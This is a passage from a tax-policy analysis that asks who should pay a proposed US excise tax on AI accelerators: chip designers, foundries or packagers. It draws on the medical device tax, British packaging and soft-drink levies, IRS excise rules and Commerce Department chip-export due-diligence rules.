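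The industry's trade association, AdvaMed, worried that one product might be taxed several times. MedCity News reports that the group asked the IRS not to rely mainly on legal title, and to consider the factors in another set of rules on contract manufacturing. Those rules are part of the tax regulations for foreign subsidiaries of American companies, and they include a test of whether a company makes a "substantial contribution" to manufacturing. According to The Tax Adviser, the factors include overseeing the process, controlling raw materials and choosing suppliers, and what a company does counts more than its contractual rights.

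The IRS's final regulations, *Taxable Medical Devices* (2012), kept the old definition of a manufacturer instead. The IRS also rejected a proposal to presume that the company listing a device with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) was its manufacturer, saying that decades of regulations, rulings and court cases already defined the term.

Companies could still ask for individual rulings. In one, the IRS (2014) considered a company that made a device and licensed all its American intellectual property rights in the device to a customer. The customer decided how many were made and took all those not for export. The IRS concluded that the company was not the manufacturer. Other taxpayers cannot rely on the ruling as precedent, but it shows that a licence can still move the tax from one firm to another.

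The IRS had trouble finding the taxpayers. *The Affordable Care Act* (2014), a report by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), compared results from the first two quarters of 2013 with the IRS's forecasts.

| First half of 2013 | Expected | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Quarterly returns reporting the tax | 9,000–15,600 | 5,107 |
| Tax reported | $1.2 billion | $913.4 million |

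Companies filed between 33% and 57% of the expected returns but reported 76% of the expected tax. Most of the companies that did not file may have been small, or the forecasts may have been too high. TIGTA could not tell how much tax companies had evaded, because the IRS did not know which ones owed it.

The FDA's register listed 16,370 businesses, but the IRS estimated that only 4,500 to 7,800 of them might sell taxable devices. The register did not include taxpayer identification numbers, so officials could not easily match it with tax returns. Industry codes on income tax returns did not reliably identify who owed the tax either. Of the 2,965 businesses that filed for the device tax, 2,007 had given a code other than the one for medical equipment manufacturing. Another 5,443 businesses had given that code but filed no device tax return.

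If the IRS had presumed that the company listing a device was its manufacturer, it would have known which company to contact first about each taxable device. This would not have solved the whole problem, since many registered businesses sold only exempt products. For accelerators, the IRS would easily find Nvidia but would be more likely to miss small designers and companies that commission a few thousand chips for their own use. A register with tax numbers would help it find them.

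### British rules for packaging and soft drinks

Under Britain's Plastic Packaging Tax, the business that makes the "last substantial modification" to packaging before it is packed or filled owes the tax. When the tax began in April 2022, it charged £200 a tonne on packaging with less than 30% recycled plastic and applied to businesses that made or imported at least ten tonnes a year, according to ICAEW's *More information on new plastic packaging tax*.

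The tax authority's guidance, *Definitions of finished components and substantial modifications for Plastic Packaging Tax*, defines a substantial modification as a process that changes the packaging's shape, structure, thickness or weight. It also lists four processes that never count: cutting, labelling, sealing, and blowing a bottle from a preform (a small moulded tube). Suppose one business imports plastic film, a second laminates it, a third cuts it and a fourth wraps food in it. The second owes the tax, because cutting does not count. If one business moulds preforms and another blows them into bottles, the first owes the tax, although the second gives the bottle its final shape.

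This treatment of bottles is odd, but businesses can look up the answer without examining who owns the plastic or the brand. Congress could use the same approach to settle who makes an accelerator. If packaging counted as a substantial modification, the packager would owe the tax. If Congress listed packaging as an excluded process, the foundry would owe it instead. The designer would owe the tax only if it made chips itself.

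The Soft Drinks Industry Levy, which covers drinks with added sugar that contain at least 5 grams of sugars per 100 millilitres, has a simpler rule. The company that packages the drink must pay, according to the section on *Charging of the soft drinks industry levy*. If a supermarket hires a bottler to make own-brand cola, the bottler owes the levy, even if the supermarket owns the recipe and supplied the sugar. Under the *Finance Act 2017*, the levy arises when the drink leaves the bottling or canning premises, or later if it goes first to an approved warehouse.

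Under *Finance Act 2017, Section 37*, the exemption for small producers depends instead on who produced the drink. The bottler's return must therefore show how much it packaged for each small producer and that producer's registration number, according to *Submit a return and pay the Soft Drinks Industry Levy*. An American tax on chip packagers that exempted small chip designers would need similar reporting.

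Both British taxes can fall on contractors without losing revenue because they are set per tonne or per litre. The bottler owes the same levy on a litre of cola whether the supermarket sells it for 50 pence or £2. A fixed tax per accelerator would also raise the same amount from a packager as from a designer, but a 10% tax on the packager's $1,100 charge would raise only $110. Congress therefore has to choose the taxpayer and the tax base together.

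### How could Congress write the rule?

Congress would first have to decide when a chip becomes a taxable accelerator. If a chip became taxable when the foundry finished the die, the foundry could be the manufacturer. If it became taxable when the packaged part passed its final test, the designer would usually be the manufacturer under the existing regulation, because it would own the materials. The statute should also provide that mounting a taxed accelerator on a board does not create a second taxable article.

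If Congress wants designers to pay a percentage of their price, it should not rely on the word "manufacturer". It could instead tax the first sale to anyone other than the design's owner or a member of the owner's corporate group. Under the second contract above, the foundry's sale to the designer would not count, so the designer would owe $3,000 when it sold the accelerator to a server builder. If the foundry used its licence to sell to someone else, it would owe the tax on that sale. Broadcom would owe tax on TPUs it sold to Anthropic but not on those it delivered to Google. Congress would need a separate charge on own use to tax the TPUs that Google keeps.

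The reference to corporate groups matters because the IRS treats affiliated companies as separate taxpayers for excise taxes. Under the medical device tax, each business unit with its own identification number had to file its own return. Without a rule for groups, a designer could sell accelerators to its own sales company at a low price and pay tax on that price. The law already allows the IRS to substitute a constructive price in some cases, but disputes over the constructive price would be expensive.

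A broader test, such as "substantial contribution", would be harder to avoid by wording a contract carefully, but its results would be harder to predict. Nvidia would probably meet it by choosing the suppliers and overseeing production, but a cloud company that relied on Broadcom for much of its chip's design might not. With only a few large taxpayers, each owing billions of dollars, one uncertain case could delay a large share of the revenue.

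Congress could also let the companies choose which of them pays. The federal section 45X credit, which subsidizes making products such as solar and battery components, raises a similar problem with contract manufacturers. The lawyers at projectfinance.law advise the parties to state in their contract which of them is the producer and will claim the credit. Only one company can claim a credit, so their interests conflict, but both gain if a tax falls on a firm that never pays it. A chip statute that allowed the choice should therefore keep the designer liable if the other firm defaults. Under Britain's plastic packaging tax, other businesses in the supply chain can similarly be jointly liable for unpaid tax, according to Baker McKenzie.

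Finally, Congress could require a public register that lists each accelerator model with the name and tax number of the company responsible for it. The statute could presume that this company owes the tax until it proves that another registered company has paid. The IRS declined to adopt such a presumption for medical devices, but Congress could write one into the law before the first return is due.

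## How would the tax work if chip designers paid it?

The company that owns an accelerator's design would register with the IRS, file quarterly returns, and pay tax on each accelerator it sold outside its corporate group or used itself. Congress could put the tax in the same chapter of the tax code as the excises on tyres and coal. That chapter already has rules for credit sales, leases, own use and sales between related companies. According to govinfo's *Internal Revenue Code*, it also taxed more than fifty kinds of business machine at 10%, including "punch card and computing machines", until Congress repealed that tax in 1965.

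Suppose the tax rate is 10% and a designer sells 10,000 accelerators to a server builder in August for $30,000 each:

1. Before its first sale, the designer registers and lists the model as taxable.
2. It invoices the builder for $300 million plus $30 million of tax. The tax arises when the builder takes title.
3. After the quarter ends in September, the designer files a return that counts the chips it sold and the chips it began to use, and pays the $30 million.
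4. If it later gives the builder a rebate, it claims back the tax on that amount.

Federal regulations exclude the tax from the taxed price (eCFR), so the invoice should list the two amounts separately. If it showed only $30,000 per accelerator, the IRS would presume that this included the tax, and the designer would owe $2,727 instead of $3,000. The designer would owe the tax even if the builder had not yet paid for the accelerators. Customers owed Nvidia $63.1 billion in late July, about 60 days of sales (Nvidia 2026), so Nvidia would sometimes have to pay the tax before its customers paid.

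### How many companies would file?

Fewer than ten companies would probably owe most of the tax.

| Company | Role | 2026 figures |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Sells its own accelerators | $89.0 billion of data centre revenue in the quarter to July |
| AMD | Sells its own accelerators | $5.8 billion of data centre revenue in the first quarter |
| Broadcom | Helps Google, Meta and others design chips | $8.4 billion of AI revenue in its first fiscal quarter, and a forecast of $10.7 billion for the second |
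| Marvell | Helps Amazon and Microsoft design chips | No comparable figure |
| Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta | Design chips mainly for their own data centres | No revenue from chips they keep |

In early 2026, Nvidia's data centre revenue was $75.2 billion a quarter, about 82% of the combined total for Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom. That total uses Broadcom's forecast for its second quarter. All the revenue figures include products other than accelerators, such as networking equipment and AMD's ordinary server processors. The figures for AMD and Broadcom come from VoxBooster, a website that compiles company statistics, and are weaker evidence than the companies' own accounts.

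The number of large companies paying the tax depends on who counts as the designer of a custom chip. If the design partners count, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom and Marvell would pay the tax on most accelerators. If the cloud companies count instead, there would be about six large taxpayers. Smaller ones would include Intel, various start-ups, and perhaps Alchip, a Taiwanese company that Storm lists alongside Broadcom and Marvell. The Machine Behind AI adds OpenAI, which is reportedly working on a chip with Broadcom.

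The tax would be cheap to run even with many small designers on the list. At $1 million a year for each remitter, the high cost assumed earlier, 50 designers would cost the government $50 million a year. A 10% tax on Nvidia's worldwide data centre revenue would raise that much in about half a day.

Relying on so few companies would make tax receipts less predictable. Nvidia's quarterly data centre revenue more than doubled in the year to July 2026, from $41.1 billion to $89.0 billion. Receipts could fall just as quickly if a few cloud companies stopped ordering.

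### What designers know and can afford

The designer's sale has the highest taxable value of any sale before the server's, and the large designers already keep detailed sales records. Nvidia publishes its data centre revenue every quarter, and outside auditors check its annual accounts. An IRS agent could compare those accounts with the excise return after subtracting revenue from networking and software. The IRS is already examining Nvidia's income tax for fiscal years 2023 and 2024. Published accounts would be much less helpful for Google, because a TPU that stays in Google's own data centre produces no sale to check. The agent would instead need records of the chips Google's suppliers delivered.

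A designer also knows the speed and memory of each chip it sells, so it can tell which chips a statute covers. It often knows who will use them, too. Nvidia sells partly through server builders and distributors, but it still reports separate data centre revenue for the largest cloud companies ($48.7 billion in the quarter to July) and all other buyers ($40.3 billion). This suggests that it can identify many of the final customers for its chips.

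Nvidia could easily afford the tax. It reported a 75% gross margin and operating income of $63.7 billion in that quarter. A 10% tax on its data centre revenue would have been $8.9 billion, or 14% of operating income, if it had passed none of the cost to customers. A rival with a 10% operating margin would lose all its operating profit unless it raised its prices.

Nvidia and AMD have already agreed to pay a 15% charge on certain chip sales to China, but Robert Goulder said in Tax Notes' *The Nvidia Deal and Taxing Exports* that it was unclear who would collect it.

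### Sales booked abroad

A designer's foreign subsidiary could take title to an accelerator in Taiwan and sell it to a Taiwanese server builder, which then ships the finished server to Texas. Both sales would take place outside the United States. Under the existing excise rules, the importer, not the designer, would owe the tax on that chip. To keep the designer as the taxpayer, Congress would have to make the parent company liable for every accelerator that its group sells for use in the United States, wherever the sale takes place.

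The designer would then need to know where each chip is going. Nvidia's reported revenue by country depends heavily on how it defines a sale's location. It used to list Singapore, where its customers centralized their invoicing, as one of its largest markets. In late 2025, it began classifying revenue by the location of the customer's headquarters. The table compares the two methods for the fiscal year that ended in January 2025. Figures under the old method come from Bullfincher's *NVIDIA Corporation's Revenue by Region*, and those under the new method come from Nvidia's *Segment Information*.

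| Location | Older method | Customer's headquarters |
|---|---|---|
| United States | $61.3 billion | $77.5 billion |
| Singapore | $23.7 billion | Not listed separately |
| Taiwan | $20.6 billion | $23.6 billion |
| China, including Hong Kong in the newer figures | $17.1 billion | $25.0 billion |

The change of method added $16.2 billion to Nvidia's American revenue, although the chips went to the same places. If Congress had taxed that revenue at 10% that year, the choice of method would have changed the tax by $1.6 billion.

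The location of a direct customer's headquarters is not a reliable guide to where the chips go either. Nvidia warns that the end customer and the shipping location may differ from the direct customer's headquarters. Between the quarter ending in April 2026 and the quarter ending in July, Nvidia's revenue from direct customers based in Taiwan rose from $12.0 billion to $27.0 billion, while revenue from those based in the United States fell from $63.8 billion to $60.1 billion. Over the same period, its sales to the largest cloud companies rose by $5.7 billion. American cloud companies may have bought more of their chips through Taiwanese server builders.

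Designers would have to report on their tax returns where each accelerator will be used. A designer that ships to a server factory in Taiwan would need a written statement from the server builder about the accelerators' final destination. Existing excise law lets a seller rely on a buyer's statement that a sale is exempt, unless the seller has reason to doubt it.

Foreign designers are harder to tax because they may have no American office, bank account or staff. The IRS could send them a bill but would have little power to inspect their books or seize their property. Of the six designers in Epoch AI's *Methodology*, only Huawei and Cambricon are foreign, so this problem would be small at first. It could grow if companies moved their chip designs to foreign parents to escape the tax. Congress could prevent that by making the importer liable whenever no registered designer had paid.

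### Chips that designers keep

Existing manufacturer's excises apply even when a company uses a taxable product it made or imported instead of selling it. Section 4218 of the tax code, quoted in Tax Notes' *Sec. 4218 Use by manufacturer or importer considered sale*, treats that use as a sale. The company owes the tax when the use begins and owes no second tax if it later sells or leases the product.

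The rule would matter most for Google. Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026) describes Google's chip programme as the most mature among the largest cloud companies.

Congress would still need to define when use begins. Under the current regulations, building a taxable article into an untaxed one counts as use. If servers were untaxed, Google could owe the tax as soon as it mounted a TPU in one, perhaps months before the server went into operation. If the servers were assembled abroad, Google could instead owe the tax as the importer, provided it owned the TPUs when they entered the country.

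The price is harder to establish. According to FindLaw's *Use by manufacturer or importer considered sale*, the tax applies to the price at which "such or similar articles" sell in the ordinary course of trade. If the company regularly sells the same article to unrelated wholesale buyers, the tax is based on its lowest established wholesale price. Otherwise, the IRS sets a constructive price after looking at what makers of similar articles charge.

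Suppose Google pays Broadcom $9,000 for each TPU, Broadcom sells the same model to an AI developer for $15,000, and an Nvidia GPU with similar performance costs $30,000. The tax could plausibly be based on any of these hypothetical prices.

| Taxed price | 10% tax per TPU | Tax on one million TPUs |
|---|---|---|
| What Google pays Broadcom: $9,000 | $900 | $0.9 billion |
| What the AI developer pays: $15,000 | $1,500 | $1.5 billion |
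| Price of a similar Nvidia GPU: $30,000 | $3,000 | $3.0 billion |

The price the AI developer paid is the best evidence, because it comes from a sale of the same chip to an independent buyer. If nobody outside Google bought TPUs, the IRS would probably look to Nvidia's price. Google could reply that this price includes Nvidia's software and unusually high profit, and that a $3,000 tax would be a third of what a TPU costs Google. But if Google paid tax only on its own cost, it would owe $2,100 less per chip than a company that bought the Nvidia GPU. The tax would then encourage more cloud companies to design their own chips.

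In the same example, it matters whether Google or Broadcom counts as the designer. Taxing Broadcom's sale to Google would be easy, because the two companies are unrelated and the sale has an invoice, but it would raise only $900. Google would therefore have a reason to let Broadcom own part of the design. The statute could settle such cases by treating the company that decides who may buy the chip as the owner of the design. A fixed tax per chip would remove the dispute over price.

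Cloud companies also rent out their chips. The regulations treat a lease as a sale if it gives the customer "an exclusive, continuous right" to possess or use a particular article. Most cloud services would not qualify, but a contract that reserved specific machines for one AI developer might. If the designer also sold the same chip model, it would pay tax on each rental payment until it had paid as much as it would owe on a sale. If it did not sell that model, it would owe 10% of every payment, with no cap on the total. On $40,000 of rent over several years, the tax would be $4,000.

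A designer could easily avoid the larger tax on leasing by briefly using the chip in its own business before leasing it out. The tax would then apply to the chip's constructive price, and the later lease would be untaxed. Congress could prevent this by taxing leased chips the same way as chips the designer uses.

### Sales to related companies

Section 4216 covers sales below the market price between companies under common control. For these sales, the IRS ignores the invoice price and taxes the price manufacturers ordinarily charge for the article. If a designer sold a $30,000 accelerator to its own sales company for $10,000, it would still owe tax on the ordinary price.

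The law also has a formula for a common type of corporate group, in which the sales company sells to independent retailers and does not regularly sell to wholesalers. The taxed price is 90% of the lowest price that the sales company regularly charges those retailers. If that price were $30,000, the designer would owe $2,700 per accelerator. However, the law does not require a minimum share of sales to be at that price. If the sales company regularly sold a few accelerators for $20,000, the designer could claim a taxed price of $18,000 for every accelerator and owe $1,800 on each.

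Server builders probably would not count as retailers, since they build the accelerator into another product. Congress could avoid both problems by taxing the first sale outside the corporate group.

The rules give another small advantage to designers that sell directly to cloud companies. A sale to a buyer that will use the chips counts as a retail sale, however many chips it includes. The tax on a retail sale is usually based on the actual price or the highest wholesale price, whichever is lower. TTB's *Constructive sale price for retail sales* lets a manufacturer use its own wholesale price only if it has a genuine practice of selling substantial quantities to wholesalers. Using the wholesale price would save little tax if the largest cloud companies already paid less than wholesalers.

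Deals between unrelated companies can also obscure the price. Nvidia has promised to buy cloud services from some of its hardware customers, and may receive a share of their revenue. In August 2026, it also agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion of obligations connected to a data centre site in Ohio for an affiliate of OpenAI. In return, the site will use Nvidia's AI hardware almost exclusively.

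A designer could charge less for a chip and take a share of the customer's revenue later. The regulations define price as everything the seller receives, including "services, or other things", so that share should count towards the price. But its value would be unknown on the day of the sale. Congress could tax the share as the designer received it, much as existing law taxes instalment payments.

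### A chip, networking and software at one price

Designers often sell accelerators together with other products. Suppose a designer charges $36,000 before tax for a package containing one accelerator, networking equipment and a software licence. It normally sells them separately for $30,000, $6,000 and $4,000, so the package is 10% cheaper.

The Internal Revenue Service's *Rev. Rul. 69-394* (1969) explains how to divide such a price:

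**Taxed price = package price × accelerator's separate price ÷ sum of the separate prices**

The accelerator accounts for $30,000 of the $40,000 total, or 75%. The taxed price is therefore $27,000, and the tax is $2,700. If the designer does not regularly sell the products separately, the ruling instead splits the package price in proportion to production costs. In the table, the accelerator costs $6,000 to produce and the networking equipment $3,000.

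| How the IRS divides the $36,000 | Taxed share | Tax at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Separate prices | 75% | $2,700 |
| Separate prices, after the designer raises the software's price to $14,000 | 60% | $2,160 |
| Production costs, with no cost for an extra copy of the software | 67% | $2,400 |
| Production costs, with $3,000 of development cost for the software | 50% | $1,800 |
| Separate prices, with compulsory software counted as part of the accelerator | 85% | $3,060 |

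The cost method usually results in a lower tax for the designer, because the accelerator has a much higher profit margin than the networking equipment. A designer could therefore reduce its tax by no longer selling accelerators separately. It could also raise the list price of its software, although the IRS could challenge a price that few customers paid.

Compulsory software might be taxable under another rule. Under the regulations, the taxable price includes any charge that a customer must pay to obtain the taxed article, such as a charge for a compulsory warranty. A charge for an optional warranty is exempt. A software licence that every buyer had to take would resemble the compulsory warranty, but the designer would argue that it was a separate, untaxed product.

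A fixed sum per accelerator would avoid these calculations. If Congress preferred a percentage, it could tax compulsory software as part of the accelerator and let designers exclude other products only if they regularly sold them separately. The designer in the example would then owe $3,060. A designer that sold nothing separately would owe $3,600 on the whole package, so designers would have a reason to keep selling the parts separately.

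## How would it work if foundries or packagers paid it?

Congress could collect a fixed sum per accelerator from the foundry or the packager, before the designer sells the accelerator, because the amount does not depend on the sale price. Each stage has only a few large companies. However, the foundry finishes its work before a complete accelerator exists, and most plants at both stages are in Taiwan.

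### One foundry would pay almost all of it

Epoch AI estimates that TSMC has about 90% of the world's capacity for making logic chips on 5-nanometre and finer processes. Its share of accelerators is probably higher, because it makes all the leading American models. Epoch AI's *AI chip supply chain constraints* says these models all use 3-nanometre to 5-nanometre processes, and SemiAnalysis' *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* reports that every main accelerator family is moving to TSMC's 3-nanometre processes in 2026.

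| Foundry | Share of capacity at 5 nanometres and below | Position in accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC | 85–95% | Makes the leading models of the four largest American designers |
| Samsung | Part of the other 5–15% | Too few working chips per wafer to win large orders |
| Intel | Part of the other 5–15% | Newest process should reach normal yields only in 2027 |

The assessments of Samsung and Intel come from Tom's Hardware's *Why TSMC grew four times faster than its foundry rivals in 2025*. Both companies could still catch up with TSMC. According to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026), they brought 2-nanometre chips to market in early 2026, before TSMC, although these were processors for phones and PCs.

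A foundry tax would reach chips that designers never sell, such as the TPUs Google keeps. Unfinished TPUs do not appear in Google's inventory, because outside partners make and package them, but TSMC's production records include every wafer. Only two or three large companies would remit the tax, so the IRS could examine those records every year. The tax would also have to cover chips that a foundry makes for itself, since Intel and Samsung design some of their own.

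But the tax would also fall on chips that nobody buys. In April 2025, new export restrictions left Nvidia with 600,000 to 700,000 unsold H20s, a slower GPU it had designed for China. Congress would need to refund the tax on chips that a designer scrapped, and officials would have to watch the chips being destroyed.

### What a foundry doesn't know about its dies

A tax on the foundry's sale would apply to only 3% of the example accelerator's selling price. TSMC earned about $63.5 billion from 3-nanometre and 5-nanometre wafers in 2025, according to Epoch AI's figures, and the four largest American accelerator designers used about a tenth of that capacity. A worldwide 10% tax on their wafers would therefore have raised only about $600 million.

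The other nine tenths went into phones, PCs and other products. Apple alone probably used more 3-nanometre wafers than the four accelerator designers combined. A tax on every advanced wafer would fall mostly on consumer electronics, so the foundry would have to identify the wafers that hold accelerators.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a Commerce Department rule on chip exports, explains why it is hard for a foundry to determine a chip's performance. A contract may forbid the foundry to analyse the customer's design file, and even an engineer who reads the file may struggle to work out how fast the chip will be. A customer can also order a modest die and then hire a packager to build it into a much more powerful product. The foundry knows which manufacturing process it used and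 the size of each die, but it may have to rely on the designer for everything else.

Some dies also fail after the foundry has sold them. Suppose a wafer holds 60 large dies and 60% of them work. The packager puts the 36 working dies into 18 accelerators, two in each, and 15 of these pass their final test. Congress wants $3,000 from each finished accelerator, or $45,000 from the wafer. The table shows what happens when the foundry improves its process so that 80% of the dies work and a wafer yields 20 accelerators that pass.

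| What the government taxes | Tax rate | Tax per accelerator at first | Tax per accelerator later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each wafer | $45,000 | $3,000 | $2,250 |
| Each die, working or not | $750 | $3,000 | $2,250 |
| Each working die | $1,250 | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| Each accelerator that passes its test | $3,000 | $3,000 | $3,000 |

A tax on wafers would fall more heavily on Samsung than on TSMC, because Samsung gets fewer working dies from each wafer. It would therefore protect TSMC, the dominant foundry, from its rivals. Taxing only working dies removes most of this problem, but the foundry may not know how many work. ASE, the largest independent packager, is testing more of the dies before packaging, according to Zeng (2026) of the research firm IDC. Partly faulty dies are another difficulty, because designers often switch off the faulty parts and sell the die in a slower product, which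 might fall outside the tax.

Even a foundry that knew which dies were good would not know where they were going. A die from Taiwan may pass through a packager in Malaysia and a server factory in Mexico before it reaches a data centre in Texas or Tokyo. When TSMC delivers the wafer, the designer may not yet have decided which customer will get the accelerators. Congress would have to either tax dies that never come to the United States or wait for the designer to report where they went, in which case the designer might as well pay the tax.

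### How a packager makes an accelerator

TSMC calls its main packaging process CoWoS, for "chip on wafer on substrate". It has four steps:

1. A machine tests each die on the finished wafer, and a saw cuts the dies apart. Epoch AI allows one to four weeks for this.
2. The packager places the working dies and stacks of high-bandwidth memory side by side on an interposer, a thin layer with very fine wiring that carries data between them.
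3. It seals the assembly and mounts it on a substrate, a small board that connects the chips to power and to the rest of the server.
4. It tests the finished package.

Epoch AI estimates a pass rate of 95–99% for the mature form of CoWoS that Nvidia used for its Hopper GPUs, which is higher than the rate for the newer form used in Blackwell GPUs.

Before the second step, the die has no high-bandwidth memory to supply it with data, and the memory cannot run an AI model on its own. After the fourth step, they are part of a single object with a serial number, which an inspector can count and whose speed can be measured against a legal definition. American export law already relies on such measurements. A January 2026 rule (Federal Register, 2026) requires companies seeking certain export licences to certify, with supporting data, that their chips operate below set performance limits. Taxing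 packages only once they pass the final test would also avoid the need for refunds for manufacturing failures.

TSMC is also the largest packager, but its share is lower than in fabrication. DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology publication, forecast world capacity of 1.3 million wafers for CoWoS and similar processes in 2026, of which 28% would be "CoWoS-like". If other companies own all the CoWoS-like lines, TSMC has about 72%. This roughly fits Epoch AI's figures, in which TSMC's monthly capacity rises from about 70,000 wafers at the end of 2025 to about 100,000 at the end of 2026, or around a million over the year.

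| Packager | Approximate share of capacity | Work on accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC | 72% | All stages of CoWoS |
| ASE, including its subsidiary SPIL | Part of the other 28% | Mounting on substrates, testing dies, and its own versions of the whole process |
| Amkor | Part of the other 28% | Orders that TSMC has no room for, and work with TSMC in the United States |
| Intel | Small but growing | Its own process, called EMIB, and some final steps for chips from TSMC |

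The smaller packagers' shares of the remainder are uncertain and change with TSMC's backlog. TrendForce's *Intel EMIB-T Push Gains Momentum as TSMC CoWoS Crunch Drives Spillover* (2026) reports that by August, TSMC's lines were fully booked and some final packaging work was going to Intel's plants in Malaysia, although DIGITIMES had thought a packaging shortage unlikely in 2026. I-Connect007's *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race* adds that SPIL and Amkor have also gained orders, and that TSMC plans to expand its capacity by more than 60% by 2027.

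These overflow orders could leave it unclear which company owes the tax. TSMC might join the dies and memory, ASE might mount them on the substrate, and another company might run the final test. Congress could tax the company that runs the final test, since its records show how many accelerators passed.

The statute should also avoid naming a particular packaging technique. Intel's EMIB connects dies with small silicon bridges instead of a full interposer, and TrendForce's *Advanced Packaging Market Trends* describes a similar process from SPIL. If the law defined an accelerator as dies on a silicon interposer, designers would have a reason to switch to bridges to avoid the tax. Some may switch anyway, as SemiAnalysis expects Google to use a version of EMIB in a future TPU.

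### Who owns the memory during assembly?

The designer usually owns the parts, so memory waiting for assembly appears in the designer's accounts. Nvidia reported $3.8 billion of raw materials in inventory in January 2026, and Epoch AI assumes that roughly half of the portion for data centre GPUs was high-bandwidth memory. Nvidia had another $8.8 billion of unfinished chips. For Google's and Amazon's chips, an outside design partner may own the parts instead.

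A tax of $3,000 would be almost three times the packager's $1,100 charge for the example accelerator. If a start-up went bankrupt after a packager had finished 10,000 accelerators for it, the packager would owe $30 million in tax on work for which it had charged $11 million. Large packagers could survive such a loss, but they would demand the tax in advance from any customer they did not trust. Congress could reduce the risk by making the designer jointly liable, or by letting the packager hold the accelerators until the designer pays.

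### What foundries and packagers already certify

The Bureau of Industry and Security's January 2025 rule shows what information foundries and packagers could give a tax authority. The bureau wrote the rule because Chinese companies were ordering restricted AI chips from foreign foundries through intermediaries and shell companies, and misdescribing what the chips could do.

The rule applies when a foundry or packager exports a logic chip made on a 16/14-nanometre or finer process, or with transistors that are not flat. It presumes that the chip is a restricted data centre chip, whatever the customer says. The exporter then needs any licence that the law requires for such chips, unless it can overcome the presumption in one of three ways:

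- **The designer is trusted.** The bureau listed 33 approved designers, including Nvidia, AMD, Google's parent Alphabet, Amazon, Broadcom and Marvell. It also created a category of "authorised" designers, which are companies with headquarters in Taiwan or certain allied countries, and no Chinese parent, that agree to give the foundry information about themselves.
- **The foundry packages the chip itself** and attests that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors. It must do this work outside Macau and countries under an American arms embargo, which include China.
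- **An approved packager packages the chip** and makes the same attestation. The original list had 24 companies, including TSMC, ASE, Amkor, Intel and Samsung.

For packages without high-bandwidth memory, the limit rises to 35 billion transistors in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029.

The company calculates a package's transistor count by multiplying the area of each die by the number of transistors the manufacturing process can fit into a square millimetre, then adding the results. If a process fits 100 million transistors into a square millimetre, an 800-square-millimetre die counts as 80 billion, and a package with two such dies counts as 160 billion. The designer cannot lower the result by describing the chip differently. The bureau chose these measures because the foundry can verify the process immediately and confirm the total with the packager.

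Foundries must also send the bureau a report within a month after each quarter ends. The report names each authorised designer and lists the products and quantities sold, with model numbers if the foundry knows them. The foundry must also complete a questionnaire about the customer, which covers, for example, whether a freight company is listed as the final destination. The bureau placed this duty on foundries because there are few of them and they can help to verify a much larger number of designers and packagers. A tax authority would need more than these reports, because foundries do not have to report sales to approved designers. Those include every large American designer of accelerators, so the reports leave out most of the chips that Congress would want to tax.

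The transistor limit is also better at ruling chips out than at identifying accelerators. The bureau considers a package with fewer than 30 billion transistors very unlikely to be an advanced AI chip, but a large laptop or server processor can exceed the limit too. Requiring high-bandwidth memory as well would exclude most of those processors, but also some real accelerators, such as the wafer-sized chips from Cerebras, which do not use it. The tax would probably need a list of models, with the transistor count used to check whether a designer had left one out.

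### The rule in 2026

Authorised status for designers in Taiwan and allied countries was due to become temporary on 13 April 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved that date to 31 December. After that, a designer will keep the status for only 180 days from the date it applies for approval. The former export control official Kevin Wolf told S&P Global that the extension preserved the status quo for allied designers.

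The rule may not have been working well. Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation* reports that a House member called on the government to enforce a Biden-era control requiring chipmakers to check their customers.

In November, the Bureau of Industry and Security tightened the rule with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The change took effect on the 19th and is open for comment until 19 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Foundries and packagers can no longer use a transistor count to clear chips for designers with a location or ultimate parent in China, Russia or other countries of concern, or in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. 이's *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (2026) explains that the change targets Chinese-owned front companies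 in Southeast Asia that split a design into several chips, each below the limit. Designers could use the same trick to avoid a tax that started at a certain number of transistors.

TSMC responded within days. According to sources cited in The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026), it is halting some orders for chips at 16 nanometres and below unless the customer obtains an American licence. This is good evidence that American rules can change what a Taiwanese plant does, but weaker evidence that the plant would pay an American tax. A foundry that breaks export controls risks losing American technology, and Congress would have to decide whether to use the same threat to collect money.

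### A percentage of the foundry's invoice or a fixed sum per package

A 333% tax on the foundry's invoice and a $3,000 tax on each package that passes its test would raise the same amount from the example accelerator if no packages failed. The amounts would differ if the foundry changed its price or if some packages failed.

| Situation | 333% tax on the foundry's invoice | $3,000 per tested package |
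|---|---|---|
| The example accelerator, with $900 of dies | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| The foundry raises its prices by 10% | $3,300 | $3,000 |
| One package in five fails its test | $3,750 | $3,000 |
| The foundry also packages the chip and sends one bill for $2,000 | $6,667 | $3,000 |
| A smaller accelerator, with $300 of dies | $1,000 | $3,000 |

Price changes are common. TSMC told customers to expect increases of 5–10% on its most advanced processes from January 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. With a 333% tax, a $90 increase in the price of the dies would cost the designer $390.

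The single bill for fabrication and packaging is a more serious problem. A designer that used TSMC for both would pay more than twice as much tax as one that hired ASE for the packaging. Congress could require TSMC to divide the bill, but TSMC would then have a reason to assign as much of the price as possible to packaging. These problems make a percentage of the foundry's invoice a poor choice.

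The last row shows a different weakness of the fixed sum. If the smaller accelerator sells for $5,000, a $3,000 tax is 60% of its price, compared with 10% for the larger one. A designer could also halve its tax by putting the contents of two packages into one. Packages have already been growing, and the tax would speed this up.

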